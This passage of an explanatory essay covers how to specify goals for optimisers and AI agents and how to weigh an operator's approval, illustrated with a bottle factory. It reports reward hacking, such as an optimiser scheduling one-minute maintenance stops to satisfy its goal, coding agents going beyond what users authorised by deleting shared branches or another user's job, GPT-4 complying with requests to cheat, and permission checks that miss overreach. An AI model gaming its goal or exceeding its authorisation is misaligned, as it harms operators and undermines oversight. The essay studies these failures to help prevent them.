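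| Outcome | Bottles made | Unsold | Overtime hours | Missed stops | Cost under the draft | Owner's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance at night | 2,400,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | EUR 3,000 | 1 |
| Two stops skipped | 2,400,000 | 0 | 50 | 2 | EUR 1,500 | 2 |
| Maintenance by day | 2,450,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | EUR 5,000 | 3 |
| Full speed all month | 3,000,000 | 600,000 | 400 | 4 | EUR 72,000 | 4 |

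When mechanics work by day, the line has to build up stock before each stop, and some of it is left over. When they work at night, the company pays them overtime.

The draft ranks five of the six pairs of months as the owner does, so the coefficient is 0.67. It differs on the two cheapest months, where it ranks skipping two stops higher because that saves EUR 1,500 in overtime and the goal has no penalty for a missed stop. "Maximise output" reverses five of the owner's rankings and ties the sixth pair, for a coefficient of −0.91.

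The manager can repair the draft by adding a charge of EUR 1,000 for each missed stop. This raises the cost of the month with two missed stops to EUR 3,500, which puts it second. The full-speed month rises to EUR 76,000 and stays last, so all six pairs now agree.

The owner's ranking doesn't settle the exact charge, though, because any charge between EUR 750 and EUR 1,750 would give the same order. The manager can narrow it down by asking the most the owner would pay in overtime to avoid missing one stop. If the answer is EUR 1,200, that should be the charge.

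It helps to get the ranking before anyone sees the costs, since a person who has seen them may just agree with them. It also helps to ask the real owner, because a manager with a bonus for low costs might have ranked the skipped stops first, and the test would not have revealed a problem.

### Examples the operator accepts or rejects

Programmers can also use individual examples to check what someone wants. Suppose somebody asks for a program that "removes duplicates" from a list containing 1, 2, 2 and 3. The result could be 1, 2 and 3, or just 1 and 3 if the person wants to drop every number that appears twice. Choosing between these two results is much quicker than reading the finished code to find out which one it produces.

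Shuvendu Lahiri, Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues at Microsoft Research developed a method called test-driven intent formalisation. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests, each of which pairs an input with a result. The user accepts or rejects a test, and the tool drops the programs that conflict with the answer. In the group's study of 15 programmers, those who used the method were better at judging whether AI-written code was correct and found the work less mentally demanding. In a separate trial with a simulated user who always answered correctly, up to five answers raised the share of correct programs by about 46 percentage points on average. The gain should be smaller with real users, who will sometimes accept a wrong test.

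Accepted tests can stay in use after the code changes. Corrections to an AI agent are harder to reuse, because people often say what is wrong without saying what would be right. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified a coding agent's work. In 135 of them, the person pointed out a problem without saying what they wanted instead. A manager gives an optimiser this kind of correction by replying "not like that" after seeing all the maintenance scheduled for the last week.

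LiveAsset compares the agent's work before and after each correction and infers what the person expected. It stores this as a requirement, with an explanation of when it applies, and checks later work against it. In one example, a user rejects a product review that claims a hair styler saves ten minutes, because the user never timed it. The system then checks other reviews for claims about experiences the user hasn't had. Liu and colleagues tested LiveAsset on five benchmarks and report better results than with other ways of storing past experience, though language models played the users.

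LiveAsset checks the agent's work after its actions have taken effect but before its reply reaches the user. This is early enough to fix a report, but the factory's schedule may already be running by then. Checking the schedule before the production line receives it would be safer.

Checks of this kind also differ from checks on whether an agent did what it was told. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built language-model judges that identified 267 of 281 errors that people had marked in records of agents' work. The judges assess the agent's plan and actions against the goal it received. A factory told to maximise output would do well on that test if it made 3 million bottles in a month, even if the operator didn't want that many.

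### Tuning a goal until it works

Many designers skip these comparisons and instead train a system, watch what it does, adjust the goal and try again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward function this way.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning assign points for the food-and-water game that Muslimani's group later used. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants had to assign points to four conditions: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither.

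In a study by Booth and colleagues, 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward function that failed to describe the task. 83 per cent of the functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners. Participants who tested an easy layout could therefore believe that they had succeeded. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method of treating a written goal as evidence of what its designer wants.

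One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for every moment when it was hungry but not thirsty, so its best strategy was to stay at the water and drink for the rest of the game. The participant had used a ranking that sounds sensible, in which being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, and being both was worst. Most participants made this kind of mistake, judging how good each moment was without considering how the points would add up.

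The same thing can happen in the factory if the manager compares single days. A day without a maintenance stop is better than a day with one because the line makes more bottles, but a year without any stops is much worse than a year with them. The owner therefore ranked whole months, though even a month may be too short to show some kinds of wear.

Tuning also tied the goals to particular learning methods. Twenty-two participants tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did far better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. One person's discarded function scored about 138,000 with an algorithm that gave their submitted function only about 1,000. A manager who has tuned a goal on one optimiser should test it again before giving it to another.

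*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 benchmark, compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot on it in simulation, examines the result and revises the function. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained robots earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and judged the movement of all nine to be unnatural. The benchmark's own reward was part of the problem, since a robot could earn a similar score by hopping backwards.

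Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video. Raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark score on simple jobs such as pressing a button (0.78), but only weakly on care tasks like this one (0.36).

Two raters are too few for precise figures, but adding raters would not fix the problem with videos. People can judge consequences only if the description includes the ones that matter. In the factory, a photograph of a tidy warehouse would not show the owner that two maintenance stops had been skipped.

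### Choosing the most useful cases

The manager picked the four months by hand. A more ambitious approach is to calculate which cases would reveal the most and use them to test the system itself. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test. The aim is a short set of questions that can be put to any robot, and that only robots with the right goal can answer correctly.

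Under one definition, a robot is aligned if everything it does is optimal by the person's reward function. Proving this with a short test requires assuming that the robot always chooses what scores best by its own reward function, and that its reward function and the person's are weighted sums of the same features, such as hours of overtime and missed stops.

Each answer rules out some weights. If the factory's optimiser would choose maintenance at night over skipping two stops, its charge for a missed stop must be more than EUR 750. If it would choose two skipped stops over maintenance by day, the charge must be less than EUR 1,750. After enough well-chosen questions, the remaining weights all lead to plans the owner would also consider best.

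The test can be very short. In one example, a robot must cross an island to reach a target without stepping into the water, and two questions are enough. One establishes that the robot would reach the target rather than keep walking, and the other that it would walk further rather than enter the water.

The proof no longer holds when the tester can ask only what the robot would do in a given position, because a robot that answers correctly once could still act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues therefore use such questions only for approximate tests.

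Tests were also built from people's preferences in a driving simulation. With a simulated person whose reward function was known exactly, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a small pilot with preferences from real people, the resulting test was right 72 per cent of the time. That is too low to rely on the test alone, but it gives some idea of how much accuracy the method loses when the person's answers are noisier.

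Brown and colleagues prove that testing a robot in two environments can be enough to check it for an infinite number of others. The tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which no factory owner can do. The robot must also still be rational, and the other environments must share the same possible situations and the same goal.

The choice of situations matters even without a proof. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that picks the driving situations most likely to expose a mistake in the reward function. With a simulated designer, these situations improved the reward function more than random ones or ones that looked difficult. In one useful case, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Similarly, an owner who tests only rush orders and breakdowns could miss a fault that appears in a quiet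 month.

### Strategies that nobody listed

The factory's repaired goal matches the owner's judgement on all six pairs, so it ranks those four months correctly, but it can still fail when conditions change. Suppose the price of overtime doubles to EUR 60 an hour. Maintenance at night now costs EUR 6,000, while skipping all four stops costs EUR 4,000, which is less than any month in the table. The optimiser would skip every stop, that month and the next. The owner was willing to tolerate two missed stops, but nobody had asked about four, or about several months in a row. A limit on missed stops would deal with this better than putting a price on them.

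A more serious gap is that none of the cases tested very short maintenance stops. The optimiser controls the schedule, so it could enter four stops of one minute each. The mechanics couldn't do any work in that time, but no stop would be missing from the schedule. There would be no overtime and no unsold bottles, so the month would cost nothing and beat every outcome the owner ranked. The proof by Brown and colleagues wouldn't help, because the optimiser's definition of a missed stop would no longer match the owner's. The manager could fix this by counting a stop only when the mechanics report that they have finished the work.

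Testing more cases makes such surprises less likely, but agreement on every case in a finite list cannot rule them out unless the owner can also justify assumptions like the ones Brown and colleagues make. A single disagreement proves that the goal has a fault.

A stronger optimiser is also more likely to expose a case that the goal fails to cover. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents often scored higher on a faulty goal but did worse at what the designers wanted. Sometimes an agent's behaviour changed abruptly once it passed a certain level of ability, and its performance on the intended goal dropped sharply. A goal that has caused no trouble for a year with a weak optimiser therefore needs new tests when a stronger one replaces it.

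The optimiser itself is probably the best source of strategies that nobody has listed. Before the line starts, the manager can have it search for its highest-scoring plans in a simulation, then show the owner several different ones. If part of a plan looks wrong, Knox and colleagues suggest changing only that part and comparing the scores. Here, the plan with one-minute stops costs nothing and the same plan with full stops at night costs EUR 3,000, so the goal rewards the trick of stopping for only a minute.

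This works only if the description includes the details the owner needs. If the simulation lists four stops but not how long they lasted, the owner will see a month with no missed maintenance and no costs, and will probably rank it first.

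## What an operator's yes shows

After the production manager finishes testing the goal, the optimiser prompts them for a final yes. That yes doesn't prove the manager wants the goal, because people also say yes when they are busy, have misread the question, or have approved the last 30 requests without any harm.

### Weighing a yes

A yes is evidence of what the operator intends. Its strength depends on how often people say yes when they intend the thing, and how often they say yes when they don't:

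> weight of a yes = P(yes | intended) / P(yes | not intended)

The weight of a yes is the probability that an operator who intends the goal would say yes, divided by the probability that an operator who doesn't intend it would say yes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the operator intends the goal after a yes are the odds before it multiplied by this weight. If both kinds of operator say yes equally often, the weight is 1 and the answer doesn't change the odds.

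Suppose the manager has typed "maximise output", and there is a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that the manager intends full output whatever the sales. If the manager would say yes 97 per cent of the time when intending full output and 86.4 per cent of the time when not, a yes multiplies the odds by about 1.12 and raises the chance to only 32.5 per cent. A better question might get a yes 95 per cent of the time from a manager who intends full output and 2 per cent of the time from one who doesn't. A yes to that question multiplies the odds by 47.5 and raises the chance to 95.3 per cent.

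In the earlier calculation, 180 days at full output earned EUR 50,000 if the company wanted the extra stock and lost EUR 360,000 if it didn't. If the manager wants what the company wants, full output makes money on average only when the chance that the company wants the stock is above about 88 per cent. A yes needs a weight of at least 16.8 to raise that chance from 30 per cent to this level. Acting on the weak yes would lose about EUR 227,000 on average, and acting on the strong one would earn about EUR 31,000.

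Nearly all the room for improvement is in the second rate. If the manager always said yes to things they intended, the weak yes would raise the chance to only 33.2 per cent. If they instead approved unintended things half as often, the chance would rise to 49 per cent.

When an operator approves almost everything, their refusal is stronger evidence than their approval. With the weaker pair of rates, a refusal lowers the chance that they intend the goal from 30 to 8.6 per cent, so the system's owner should take it seriously.

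### How often people approve what they should refuse

The rates of 97 and 86.4 per cent come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and in everyday use people approve 97 per cent of these requests.

The other rate comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

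The weight of 1.12 combines data from real users and paid testers, and it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone with a real database. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which could explain part of the decline.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It tested its own automatic check on the same commands, and the check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The article announced that this check would replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers. In a blog post named after the article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he points out that the check would still have missed 11 per cent of the commands. Anthropic still advises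 people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent shows them, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. This shows that the same kind of user who approves nearly every command will say no to a different kind of question. The figures don't show how strongly approving a plan indicates that the user intends it, because plans may be wrong more often than commands, and rejecting one may be the normal way to ask for changes.

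Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both rates in the same people, none of whom worked in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who were asked to decide on every action approved 94.1 per cent of the required ones and 40.3 per cent of the others. That gives a yes a weight of about 2.3, enough to raise the chance that an action was required from 30 per cent to 50 per cent.

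The true weight could be higher. The action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Without it, the 40.3 per cent falls to 32 per cent. Some participants may also have said yes to the lounge pass sincerely, but only because being asked about it made them want one.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving an agent's actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve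 without close review. Heavier use of agents may explain part of this, but the link remained after adjusting for use. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

### What the question has to show

Many approval prompts give people too little information to judge what they're approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script.

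*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts for plans and file edits show the most information, while most prompts in real products show a single line of raw command. That may be one reason Claude Code users reject plans so much more often.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to have better information. In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Nobody could tell from the request alone that sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

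Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The simplest display briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but quoted the instruction at the top and stated the combined consequence just above the buttons, with links to the steps that supported it.

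Here are the weights from these studies, with the chance that a yes would give if it started at 30 per cent.

| Source of the two rates | Yes to what people wanted | Yes to what they didn't | Weight | Chance after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two populations | 97% | 86.4% | 1.1 | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | about 42% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 50% |
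| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 | about 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | about 60% |
| Hypothetical better question | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 95.3% |

Most of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' study came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, bad approvals were 7.9 percentage points less common than with the full log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points less common to 3.8 points more common. People took about 33 seconds with the stated consequence, compared with 16 with the short description, and approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

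None of these weights is close to the 16.8 that the factory needs. The studies cover single actions by office and coding agents, so the figures for a production goal could be quite different. But an owner who assumes a well-written question will get rates of 95 and 2 per cent is expecting much better results than anyone in these studies achieved.

### What a yes covers

Even a sincere yes applies only to what the person had in mind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, and copies can exist on both a developer's computer and a shared server. The agent found branches on the server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones, and the deletion was irreversible.

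Another user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. In both cases the user had clearly consented to something, and the agent filled in the details.

Anthropic's automatic check therefore treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it doesn't count a question such as "can we fix this?" as an instruction. It also ignores the agent's own explanations, so that these can't lead the check to conclude that the user has already agreed.

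Anthropic tried the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user authorised, and the check still let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history, and approving one action doesn't mean approving the next similar one. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

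A stricter reading of consent also blocks more harmless actions. The first of the check's two stages errs towards blocking, and on its own it missed only 6.6 per cent of the 52 actions. But it also blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, compared with 0.4 per cent for both stages together. A system that blocks one harmless action in 12 will send people many unnecessary questions, and they may start answering those by reflex too.

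Suppose the factory's optimiser reports that 200,000 returned bottles are blocking the stock counter, and the manager replies, "Get rid of them." If the optimiser could give orders to the warehouse, it might have the bottles crushed. The manager may only have wanted them moved, because the company needs them as evidence for a claim against its glass supplier. If the optimiser had them moved first, they could still be crushed later.

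Approvals can also last longer than people expect. If the manager agrees to full output for one week to serve a new customer, that doesn't show that they want it the following week. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that some coding tools now separate a single approval from permission for a whole session. It also warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. For example, an optimiser might infer from ten quick approvals that the manager likes extra stock, when the manager may only have been busy.

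### When to ask during a task

An operator's yes at the start of a task with many steps can't cover mistakes the system makes later, and a check at the end may come too late. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put checks between the start and the end. They first watched eight people supervise AI agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start, searched for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

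Small error rates add up quickly over such a task. An agent that gets each step right 87.5 per cent of the time completes eight steps without a mistake only about 34 per cent of the time. But each check takes time as well. Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time from the last verified step, i, if the next check comes after step j:

> T(i, j) = check + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [find + fix + redo + R(m − 1)]

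R(k) is the shortest expected time to finish the task from step k, and the sum runs over every step m where the first error could be. The method works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the best next check for each possible starting point. In one five-step example, the agent gets the first two steps right 70 per cent of the time and the others 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Once the first step is verified, the best plan is to check after the second and third steps and then at the end.

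Zhou and colleagues tested this on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.54 per cent. Most participants (81 per cent) also preferred checks along the way. The saving was about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early and about 2 per cent when it made it in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks added 4.5 per cent to the total time.

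Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that every result is clearly right or wrong, and that people always recognise an error when they check. Anthropic's testers recognised very few errors, and even fewer after many prompts, so adding checks could make each one less reliable. The model doesn't account for this. It also counts only time, although Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions as a future extension.

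A factory can't redo a month of production, so a late check does more harm there than in the experiment. The best times to ask the manager are before the line first speeds up and after its first day at the new speed. With the reserve of 160,000 bottles, the next natural time to check is day 8, when the warehouse should be full if sales hold steady. If it fills on day 5, the forecast behind the manager's original yes was wrong in some way.

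### Operators who prefer a vague goal

The operators discussed so far were careless or mistaken. But some operators may want a goal to stay vague, because the system can then do things for them that they wouldn't ask for openly.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people report die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, instructing it in one of three ways.

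| How people took part | What they did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported themselves | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| Wrote rules | Told the machine what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose training data | Picked one of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
| Set a goal | Turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

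In the goal-setting group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the honest share ran from 8 to 19 per cent. In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was much the same, with an interval of 10 to 25 per cent for those who set a goal. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives the honest share in the goal-setting groups as 12 to 16 per cent.

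The dial makes people look somewhat more dishonest than the other methods do, because only the setting at the accuracy end counted as honest and a setting even one notch away counted as partly dishonest. Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers actually reported, and their main findings held. Relabelling the ends of the dial as "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" didn't change the pattern either.

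People in the training-data group could probably tell what they were choosing. When the researchers showed the three datasets to other people, the most common prediction for each machine's behaviour was correct. Vagueness seems to have given participants an excuse more than it misled them, though the experiments don't directly show what each person was thinking. The drop from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules surprised the researchers, and it suggests that delegating has some effect even when the instructions are clear.

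Vagueness may matter less when people have to put a request into words. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. The writers classed about 25 per cent of these instructions as asking for some cheating, a share similar to that in the group that wrote rules. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other people to, but according to the institute, GPT-4 followed 93 per cent of the requests for full cheating, while human helpers followed 42 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap may have changed. Still, a person who refuses gives the operator a chance to reconsider.

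The results show that the form of the question can change what people ask for. They don't show that 85 per cent of managers who set broad goals are acting dishonestly, because the sums were tiny and the participants were strangers to the researchers. A manager with a bonus for output might happily turn a dial towards "production" but refuse to approve "skip all four maintenance stops this month". If the manager confirms only the goal, the owner can't tell whether they would also have approved skipping the maintenance.

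### Wording, timing and choosing who answers

A good confirmation quotes the operator's goal, gives the exact action and states its consequence in figures. It should also spell out any unpleasant means, so that nobody can approve the result while ignoring how the system will get it. Offering a choice works better than a yes button, because the operator has to read the options to choose between them. For the original goal, the optimiser could ask:

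> Your goal is "maximise output". At 100,000 bottles a day and current sales, the factory will have 3.6 million unsold bottles after 180 days. They will cost EUR 360,000 if nobody buys them. Choose one:
>
> A. Make 80,000 bottles a day.
>
> B. Make 100,000 bottles a day until this date: ____, for this customer: ____.
>
> The line will make 80,000 bottles a day until you choose.

An operator who clicks without thinking will probably choose A, which does little harm. To choose B, the operator must enter a customer's name, as in the earlier question about extra stock, and a date that limits how long the approval lasts.

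An owner should save confirmations for decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, and settle as much as possible beforehand. People resist deciding in advance. A second group in Yan's experiment wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, marking each "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the actions that went beyond the day's tasks, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked about each action. Yan can't say why, and the two groups didn't see quite the same requests. But both groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is a poor sign that the rules are working. A fixed rule is safer than a confirmation request if the factory should never skip a maintenance stop.

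The optimiser should ask again when the facts behind an approval have changed, but it shouldn't keep asking the same question until it gets a yes. If a manager refuses four times and agrees the fifth time, the owner needs to see all five answers.

The person who answers should know the relevant facts and have no reason to prefer a yes. For extra stock, that would be someone who sees the sales figures and whose bonus doesn't depend on output. The production manager can still explain why the line needs to run faster. To test how reliable someone's approvals are, the owner can include a few proposals the company is known not to want and count how many the person approves.

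A second person helps if they answer separately. Two independent yeses with a weight of 2.3 each would raise a 30 per cent chance to about 70 per cent, and it would take four to pass the 88 per cent that full output requires. With a weight of 1.12, it would take 25. These calculations assume each person judges the question independently. If the second person sees the first one's yes, or both rely on the same mistaken sales report, the second yes may add almost nothing.

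## Why a person who doubts the goal may still go along with it

A second person's approval adds little if that person had doubts and said nothing. Suppose the bottle factory is still running on the original instruction, "maximise output". The shift supervisor sees pallets filling a previously empty corner of the warehouse and thinks there is a one in five chance that the company doesn't want these bottles. The supervisor has the authority to stop the line but lets it run. This is deference, which means going along with a goal or recommendation despite doubts about it.

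A supervisor who doubts the goal but goes along with it looks the same to an observer as one who never noticed a problem, because the production line keeps running either way. But the one who missed the problem needs better information or more time, while the one who saw it needs a safe way to act on the doubt.

It also matters what the doubt is about. A supervisor who wonders whether the factory sells only 80,000 bottles a day can check the sales records, but one who wonders whether the company wants stock it can't sell can find out only from the owner.

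Psychologists have mostly studied a narrower problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Their experiments usually test whether people accept a wrong answer to a question that has a known right one. The researchers rarely record whether participants had doubts, and they don't ask participants to judge a goal, so we can only infer how the findings apply to a supervisor who doubts one.

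### Missing the problem

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes.

Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules about which emissions counted. Only 21 per cent correctly judged a figure that was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules.

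The large gap suggests that many participants didn't see the harder mistakes, since people who had seen a mistake and let it pass would probably have let typing errors pass too. "Maximise output" is one of the harder mistakes, because every number in the production schedule can be right while the schedule serves the wrong purpose.

### The system may know better

An overseer who doubts the goal may still assume that the system has information they lack. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how readily people accept an AI's answers to puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

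In three experiments with 1,372 participants, most people could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

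| Condition in the first experiment | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and correct | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

Without the assistant, people got more than half of the puzzles wrong, often presumably by choosing the same tempting answer, so the figure of 79.8 per cent is not the share who gave up a right answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better guide to the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people didn't consult the assistant. Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

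Shaw and Nave distinguish "cognitive surrender", or accepting a tool's answer without checking it, from using a tool and still checking the result. Their data show which answers people gave, but not whether anyone doubted an answer and followed it anyway. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle made people less accurate but didn't clearly change how often they followed wrong answers (72.3 per cent with the limit, 74.6 per cent without).

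Experts are also susceptible, though apparently less so. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert whose unaided estimate had been right accepted a wrong suggestion. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since people don't always repeat their own estimates exactly. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

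A supervisor who defers for this reason will say something like "the optimiser must have its reasons". An observer can ask what those reasons might be. If the supervisor answers that the optimiser has order data from the sales office, that is a real reason, and someone can check it. A supervisor who can't name any information the optimiser has is relying on its reputation.

### Trusting a system too little

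People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting automated advice even when it is likely to be better than their own judgement. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

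They looked for both mistakes in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups were similar in age, and all the members of the public had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

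In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, members of the public followed wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The paper also reports lower rates of 9 and 3.9 per cent, apparently because these count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told it had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. An owner should want an overseer's trust to depend on the system's record, as the cadets' did.

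Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they haven't proved it. The cadets did the experiment in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

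They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. But this figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it probably greatly exaggerates aversion to AI advice. Beck and colleagues provide clearer evidence of a trade-off. Among the 1,230 participants whose attitudes they had measured a week earlier, those who viewed AI less favourably caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct suggestions, and were still more accurate overall.

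Teaching the supervisor to distrust the optimiser could therefore prevent a surplus but also cause needless stoppages. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much harm a surplus and a needless stoppage would each do.

### The goal belongs to somebody else

An overseer may be fairly sure a goal is wrong and still think changing it is somebody else's job. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the best-known evidence for this. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he told 40 men they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter instructed each man to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

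These experiments resemble the supervisor's situation more closely than the puzzles do, because many participants clearly had doubts. They sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, but continued when he told them the experiment required it.

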